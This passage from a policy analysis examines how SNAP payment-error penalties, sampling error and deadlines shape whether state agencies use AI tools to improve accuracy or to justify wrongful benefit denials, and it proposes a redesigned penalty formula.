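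Agencies can save money by auditing AI use through reviews they already do. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) instructs states to complete their yearly samples of both paid and denied claims. If states also recorded whether AI helped with each claim and what it suggested, they could study its use without drawing a new sample.

Privacy is a concern because reviewers read about people's health, income and families, and may contact their employers. The EDPS checklist recommends hiding sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't need. Reviewers will still have to see some sensitive data, such as the medical bill behind a medical deduction. But reviewing a few hundred files exposes far fewer people than copying the whole database to an outside auditor, and using fictional test cases exposes nobody.

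Staff may reasonably object to software that times them and records every click. Managers could use the data to punish slow workers, which would discourage the checking that the audit is meant to encourage. Under the EDPS checklist, failures should lead to a search for underlying causes, not scapegoats. Giving individual records only to the inspector and showing managers only team results could support this.

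Some managers will want individual results so they can correct people's mistakes. The IRS already assigns training to employees who make errors, but TIGTA found the same problems recurring in its quality reports from October 2020 to July 2025. Individual training may have helped some employees, but it didn't solve the problem.

### Warning signs

The table lists patterns that should make an inspector suspicious, along with an innocent explanation for each and a way to test it.

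| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff change almost no drafts | The AI is nearly always right | Decide a random sample of unchanged drafts again and plant some errors |
| Changes suddenly become rarer | The agency installed a better model | Compare the date with changes in quotas and software, and measure the new model's error rate |
| Staff accept drafts within seconds | The cases are simple renewals | Compare times for simple and complex cases |
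| Denials rise in busy weeks | More ineligible people applied | Decide denials from busy and quiet weeks again |
| Few people appeal | Few denials are wrong | Contact a random sample of people who didn't appeal |
| More people withdraw | They found work | Ask a sample why they withdrew and see how many reapply |
| Staff catch overpayments but miss wrongful denials | The planted denials were harder to spot | Give the same cases to reviewers who have plenty of time |
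| Accuracy rises after the AI arrives | The AI helped | Compare it with current cases that staff decide without AI |

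## Setting penalties that protect accuracy as well as speed

If an inspector finds that a SNAP office wrongly refuses one applicant in ten, USDA can ask the state for a corrective plan but can't charge it money. A similar rate of wrong payments could cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars. Congress could change this difference, as well as how steeply the charges rise, how reviewers measure errors, and what happens to an office that takes longer to check a case. Each change would affect what managers use AI for, and most have a drawback.

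### Charging for wrongful denials

A state that refused every application would have a payment error rate of zero, as FRAC (2026) points out. The obvious remedy is to charge states for wrongful denials too, but the official figures on those denials aren't yet good enough to base penalties on.

USDA published a breakdown of the mistakes behind the 44 percent case and procedural error rate for fiscal 2022. In 17 percent of denials and terminations, the file did not support the agency's stated reason, according to *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. In about 20 percent, the letter was inaccurate or unclear. Even the 17 percent doesn't show how many eligible people the states refused, because reviewers don't go on to find out whether the household qualified or how much it lost. For example, a state may have refused a household over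 a supposedly missing pay stub that was in the file, but the household earned too much to qualify anyway.

Somebody would have to investigate refusals as thoroughly as payments. In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) estimate that SNAP's quality control costs about $92 million a year, or roughly $1,700 a case, because each review takes about nine hours. Investigating as many refusals as payments would about double that cost, which would still be small beside the $11 billion a year that Rachidi says states could owe under cost sharing.

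The size of the charge matters as much as having one. Let x be the chance that a household is ineligible, and let r be the price of wrongly refusing a household divided by the price of wrongly paying it. A state that cared only about these prices would refuse when

x > r / (1 + r)

In a state with a 10 percent error rate, r is now about one-ninth, which gives the 10 percent cutoff described earlier. If a wrongful refusal cost half as much as a wrongful payment, the cutoff would be 33 percent, and if they cost the same, it would be 50 percent. Some taxpayers would find 50 percent too lenient, since the state would pay people who were only slightly more likely than not to qualify. But the same dollar matters more to a family without food, and a state that didn't want to take the risk could check the file further before deciding.

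Congress should also decide whether to penalize states for missing paperwork. Since fiscal 2022, USDA has told reviewers to treat a household as ineligible when certain forms or signatures are missing, and to count its whole benefit as an overpayment. Reviewers used to find out first whether the household qualified. These overpayments resemble the "paper errors" that inflated AFDC's error rates. They also affect the value of AI to a state, because a tool that only looked for missing signatures could lower the error rate considerably without making any benefit more accurate.

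### Changing the denominator

Corinth's proposal to divide errors by the benefits that households should have received would remove the reward for small overpayments. It would also raise every state's error rate, because overpayments exceed underpayments everywhere. CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* reports that overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of the national rate in fiscal 2025, and Henderson's *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years* (2026) gives the full rate as 10.62 percent.

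Corinth estimated the effects of the new formula in AEI's *How Fixing SNAP’s Payment Error Rate Formula Would Change State Cost Shares* (2026). The average state's rate would rise by 0.92 percentage points. If Congress applied the formula to fiscal 2025, nine states would together owe $548 million more for fiscal 2028. Seven others, including New York and Florida, would owe $3.24 billion less, because their rates would rise above 13.33 percent and exempt them. Congress could avoid that odd result by waiting to apply the formula until the exemption ends.

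Rachidi opposes the change. She argues that underpayments harm poor households directly and immediately. That may be a good reason to penalize underpayments more heavily than overpayments, but Congress could do so openly by counting each underpaid dollar as, say, $1.25. The current formula gives underpayments an extra weight that grows with the state's error rate, and her argument does not justify rewarding a state for paying someone $58 too much.

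The new denominator would not help people whom the state wrongly refuses. In a state with a 10 percent error rate, paying $300 to an ineligible household would count as $300 of error instead of $270, while refusing an eligible one would still count as about $30. Approving a household that might be ineligible would become slightly riskier for the state, so this change works better alongside a charge for wrongful denials.

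### How much of the error rate is chance

Because the payment error rate comes from a sample, chance alone can move a state into a different cost-sharing band. In fiscal 2023, federal reviewers rechecked between 155 and 428 cases per state. Bauer and Schanzenbach report an average standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95 percent confidence interval is more than 4 points wide, while the middle bands are only 2 points wide.

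Illinois had an error rate of 9.91 percent that year, with a standard error of 1.00. Its interval was

9.91 ± 1.96 × 1.00, or 7.95 to 11.87 percent

This range overlaps three bands. Bauer and Schanzenbach then treated 9.91 percent as the true rate and found that a fresh sample would have had a 50.8 percent chance of putting the state in the 10 percent band and a 46.4 percent chance of putting it in the 15 percent band. A state that issues $2.0 billion in benefits would therefore face nearly even odds of owing an extra $100 million.

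Chance can also hide real improvement. If a state with an average standard error lowers its true rate by one point in a year, there is still about a one-in-four chance that its measured rate won't fall.

A state's rate in one year helps predict its rate in the next. Corinth found that states' rates in fiscal 2024 explain 76 percent of the variation in their 2025 rates. Five states have stayed below 6 percent every year since 2022, which chance alone would hardly produce. Bauer and Schanzenbach therefore go too far when they say that changes in the rate are mostly luck and that one year's precision does little to predict the next year's. The rate separates good states from bad ones fairly well, but it can't reliably place a state in a 2-point band.

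Sampling error also changes what a state gains by improving. In the earlier example, a state with $2.0 billion in benefits saved nothing by cutting its measured rate from 9.9 to 8.1 percent. But when managers decide whether to buy an AI tool, they don't know next year's measured rate. The last column of this table gives the average bill over many possible samples, assuming a standard error of 1.1 percentage points and no exemption for high rates.

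| True error rate | Bill if measured exactly | Average bill with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8 percent | $300 million | $276 million |
| 9.9 percent | $200 million | $242 million |
| 8.1 percent | $200 million | $155 million |
| 7.9 percent | $100 million | $145 million |
| 5.9 percent | $0 | $49 million |

Cutting the true rate from 9.9 to 8.1 percent now saves $87 million on average, or about $2.40 for each dollar of error prevented. So a state in the middle of a band has more reason to buy an accuracy tool than the official bands suggest, if its managers consider the odds. Managers who look only at last year's official rate may still conclude that accuracy is worth nothing to them.

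SNAP's older penalty, still in force, allows for sampling error. USDA can fine a state only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its error rate is more than 105 percent of the national rate for two years in a row. If cost sharing also used the lower end, Illinois's error rate would have counted as 7.95 percent, and the state would have paid 5 percent of benefits. But this would reward imprecision. If Illinois had sampled a quarter as many cases, the standard error would be about 2.00 and the lower end 5.99 percent, so the state would pay nothing. Bauer and Schanzenbach agree that intervals would not solve the problem, and they want Congress to repeal cost sharing.

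A larger sample would help, but halving the standard error takes about four times as many reviews. If costs rose in proportion, the yearly cost of quality control would go from $92 million to about $370 million. The December farm bill deal would postpone the charge without enlarging the sample.

### A gradual charge

Congress could replace the bands with a charge of, say, $2.50 for each dollar of error above 6 percent of benefits, up to the present maximum. A state with $2.0 billion in benefits and an error rate of 9.9 percent would owe $195 million. Cutting its error rate from 10.0 to 9.9 percent would save it $5 million, instead of the $100 million it would save under the current bands.

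The gradual charge would make cheating less tempting. Reviewers examined 45,467 SNAP cases in fiscal 2023, an average of just under 900 per state, so one entirely incorrect payment of average size adds about a tenth of a percentage point to a state's error rate. Under the bands, a state reviewer who overlooks one such payment could save the state $100 million.

A gradual charge without exemptions would also ensure that a state never owed more because its error rate had fallen. Cato Institute (2026) cites Senator Brian Schatz's complaint that this happened to Hawaii, which faced more than $30 million in charges as a result of cutting its rate from 20.94 to 6.68 percent in a year.

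A gradual charge alone would not make bills much more predictable. For the state at 9.9 percent, chance would typically move the yearly bill by about $55 million, compared with $57 million under the bands. Averaging the error rate over three years would reduce this movement to about $32 million under the gradual charge but only to $50 million under the bands, because a state near a threshold would still fall on one side or the other.

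The House Agriculture Committee's *Holding States Accountable*, which argues for cost sharing, compares hypothetical state shares based on the 2023 error rate with shares based on a ten-year average. The drawback of using an average is that states that improve quickly keep paying for old mistakes. A governor with two years left in office may see little reason to buy a tool whose savings arrive mostly after the next election.

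### Deadlines that count only correct decisions

Congress could add an accuracy requirement to each deadline. The simplest version is a floor, where an office gets credit for its on-time rate only if at least 95 percent of its decisions are correct. But the floor would be another threshold, so an office at 94 percent would work hard on accuracy, while one at 80 percent would have little hope of reaching the floor and no reason to decide quickly either.

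A better measure is the share of all applications that get a correct decision by the deadline. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 applications.

| | Decided on time | Share of those correct | Correct and on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried office | 950 | 88 percent | 836 |
| Careful office | 880 | 97 percent | 854 |

The hurried office scores better on timeliness alone, but the careful one scores better on the combined measure. Undecided applications count as failures, so an office can't improve its score by ignoring its backlog. Hasty refusals of eligible people also count as failures. The combined measure costs more because it requires a sample of thoroughly investigated decisions. A decision on day 31 also counts the same as one on day 90, so an office has a reason to abandon late cases unless another charge grows with the delay.

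Another option is to pause the deadline while a caseworker makes a documented check, such as calling an employer about a disputed wage. The office would be less likely to miss the deadline because of a check, but the applicant would still be waiting for food. An office struggling to meet its deadlines could also claim a check on every case. A workable rule might allow one pause of up to seven days, require the caseworker to name the disputed fact, and pay provisional benefits in the meantime. SNAP already lets states postpone most verification when a household's need is immediate. If the household turns out to be ineligible, though, the state has made an overpayment, and Rachidi cites research suggesting that states recover less than 20 percent of overpayments.

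### How much delay is worth how much error

Penalizing both delay and error implies an exchange rate between them. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) studied what rate the public would accept. In 2022, they surveyed 987 Americans, representative of the country by age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents imagined that public servants took eight weeks to decide a welfare claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 percent more claims. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

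About half of them, 506 people, answered for themselves. On average, making the AI a week faster offset a loss of about 2.4 percentage points in accuracy. Only 21 percent of these people were claiming welfare benefits, so the average mostly reflects people who weren't. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI in all 36 combinations, by an average of 5.9 points on the slider.

The other half guessed how the opposite group would answer. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points. In a British survey of 1,462 people, non-claimants overestimated it by 4.2 points even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants guessed non-claimants' views fairly accurately. A legislature made up mostly of people who have never claimed benefits could easily make the same mistake as the non-claimants.

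The British respondents were willing to give up 5 points of accuracy to save a week of waiting, about twice as much as the Americans. They imagined a four-week wait, while the Americans imagined eight weeks, so people may care about the proportion of the wait that the AI saves. The British respondents also slightly preferred public servants even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate, so some of the resistance to AI had nothing to do with errors.

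These surveys are a weak basis for setting a penalty. The wording "5 percent more false rejections" could mean five more wrongful refusals in every 100 claims or a 5 percent rise in a small number of wrongful refusals, and opinions of AI may have changed since 2022. If an office nonetheless applied the American answer, it would accept a 2.4-point drop in accuracy to decide cases a week sooner. For 1,000 eligible applicants, that would save 1,000 weeks of waiting in total but add 24 wrongful refusals. The time lost would equal the time saved if each refused household went without benefits for about 42 weeks.

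Many wrongly refused families return sooner than that, which makes the trade look generous to speed's critics. But the trade looks worse when money is counted, because a household that waits an extra week eventually gets back pay, while one that reapplies after a wrongful refusal usually gets nothing for the months in between unless it appeals. The trade also gives a thousand households a small gain and puts the whole loss on 24, which may be why people who could be among the 24 like it less.

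### Paying for checks and staff

A reward for each recorded check can lead staff to open documents without reading them. A state could instead earn a discount on its penalty when its staff catch enough of the errors planted in test cases, including wrongful refusals. USDA would have to write and run the tests, because a state could save money by making them easy. Staff may also learn to recognize test cases, so the discount should be small compared with the charges for real errors.

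Congress could also fund staff instead of fining agencies. At $40 an hour, $100 million would pay about 1,200 caseworkers for a year. Raising the federal share of administrative costs from 25 percent back to 50 percent would let a state hire 50 percent more people without spending more of its own money.

Supporters of cost sharing reply that gentler methods have failed. *GOP's new landmark bill forces states to pay*, from Fox Business, reports that the Republican chairs of the two agriculture committees called earlier penalties "slap-on-the-wrist." *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (Turman, 2026) argues against letting high-error states keep billing federal taxpayers. Hiring more staff would not necessarily make refusals more careful, either. If states are still penalized only for wrong payments, managers will have the new staff check payments.

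Under SNAP's older penalty, a state can spend up to half of its fine on improving its program, for instance on training or computer systems. It must pay the other half only if it performs badly enough to be fined again the following year. This keeps money in an office that needs it, though some states will spend it on things they would have bought anyway.

### Rules for deployers and rules for models

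Most AI laws require organizations to follow procedures and do not penalize them for wrong decisions. The EU's AI Act covers companies that make high-risk systems, such as AI that judges eligibility for public benefits, and organizations that deploy them. It sets duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight, among other things, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. For example, an organization that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to overrule the system.

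Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties for benefits systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Act allows large fines for breaking the duties, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What a wrong decision costs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI makers and deploying organizations, from December 2027 for benefits systems | Nothing by itself; fines are for breaking the duties |
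| White House memo on high-impact AI (2025) | Federal agencies | Nothing by itself; an agency must stop using a system that breaks the rules |
| California's law on AI in health insurance | Insurers, since 2025 | Nothing by itself; the regulator can fine a failure to follow the review rules |
| SNAP cost sharing | States, from October 2027 | A charge for wrong payments, but only a small indirect one for wrongful denials |
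| Lawsuits | States and insurers | Sometimes damages, often only the money owed |

The White House memo requires agencies to test high-impact systems, monitor them, train staff and offer appeals. The memo covers Veterans Affairs but not a state's SNAP office. California requires a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity, and Arizona has had a similar rule since July 2026. A clinician who has 1.2 seconds per case could formally comply with such a rule unless the regulator also checked how cases were reviewed.

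Procedures can still reduce errors. Checking becomes more worthwhile if training helps staff catch more errors, or if a law forces an agency to find out that its model is wrong in 5 percent of cases. Rules for AI makers can lower the model's error rate, which helps even in an office that never checks. But neither kind of rule gives caseworkers more time per case or removes a manager's financial reason to prefer refusals.

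Organizations can be held liable for wrong decisions, but they often owe little. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), a case about Illinois taking too long to decide aid applications, the Supreme Court held that federal courts can't order a state to pay benefits it wrongly withheld in the past. For most employer health plans, federal law largely limits patients to recovering the benefit the plan owed them. With limits like these, an organization still saves money by refusing claims whenever some people don't contest the refusal.

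### A redesigned SNAP penalty

One possible penalty combines several of these changes. It would charge a state

O + U + W − 0.06T + $43 × late weeks

O is the amount overpaid, U is the amount underpaid, and W is what eligible households lost through wrongful refusals, for up to six months each. T is what all eligible applicants and recipients should have received. The state would pay nothing for errors up to 6 percent of T and a dollar for each dollar of error above that. USDA would average the amounts over three years, and federal reviewers would investigate the refusals.

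The $43 comes from the American survey. It is 2.4 percent of the $1,800 a household would lose if it were wrongly refused $300 a month for six months. Using the British answer would give $90, and a figure that gave more weight to claimants' views might well be lower.

In an invented state, eligible households should receive $2.0 billion. The state buys one AI model and can use it in either of two ways. All amounts are in millions, and the redesigned bill leaves out late weeks.

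| Use of the AI | Overpaid | Underpaid | Wrongly refused | Bill under cost sharing | Redesigned bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160 | $25 | $60 | $208 | $125 |
| Flags doubtful households, which must send more proof | $100 | $25 | $130 | $97 | $135 |
| Finds errors in both directions and rechecks refusals | $120 | $15 | $30 | $104 | $45 |

Under cost sharing, both uses cut the bill roughly in half, and demanding more proof saves slightly more. Under the redesigned penalty, demanding more proof costs the state $10 million, while rechecking refusals saves it $80 million. The model is the same in both rows, so here the penalty determines whether it helps or harms eligible families. The redesign still allows strictness. If the stricter policy had wrongly refused $50 million more, rather than $70 million more, it would have saved the state $10 million.

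The change also affects the caseworker with a doubtful file on day 29. Under the current measures, refusing is the safest choice for the office. With the change, suppose the household has an even chance of qualifying for $300 a month. Refusing or approving it now would each cost the state $900 on average, assuming a wrong approval would last six months, while waiting a week for the missing pay stub would cost $43.

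The charge for delay is small overall. If the state approved 100,000 households three weeks late, it would owe about $13 million, so applicants would still need the courts when an office falls badly behind. The estimate of W would also be rough. If reviewers investigated 400 refusals and found 10 percent wrong, the margin of error on $60 million would be at least $18 million. Investigating 1,600 refusals would halve that margin and cost roughly $2 million more.

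States would find new ways to lower their bills. The formula covers only people who apply, so an office could discourage applications by leaving its phones unanswered or making its online form harder to finish. USDA could publish call waiting times and the share of forms people abandon, and send testers to apply. Caseworkers might also talk applicants whose eligibility is uncertain into withdrawing, so reviewers should sample withdrawals as well as refusals.

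Some wrongly refused families will have moved by the time reviewers look for them. If USDA drops the cases reviewers can't complete, a state gains by keeping poor contact records, but if it counts them all as errors, the state is penalized when people don't want to talk to reviewers. A reasonable compromise would be to assume that these cases have the same error rate as similar refusals that reviewers could check.

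AI could also make bad refusals harder to detect. A language model can write a thorough, confident explanation for any decision, and a state could use one to fill its files with persuasive reasons for refusing people. Reviewers who read only the file would approve more bad refusals.

The biggest obstacle to the redesigned penalty may be that it brings in less money than cost sharing, and Congress is counting on the savings. Before the invented state improves, it would owe $125 million under the redesigned penalty, compared with $208 million under cost sharing. Congress could make up the difference by charging more than a dollar for each dollar of error. But a higher rate would also give states more reason to discourage applications, which the formula doesn't count. It might even lead some states to drop SNAP. Times Republican reports that the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities already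 sees that danger in the present law.
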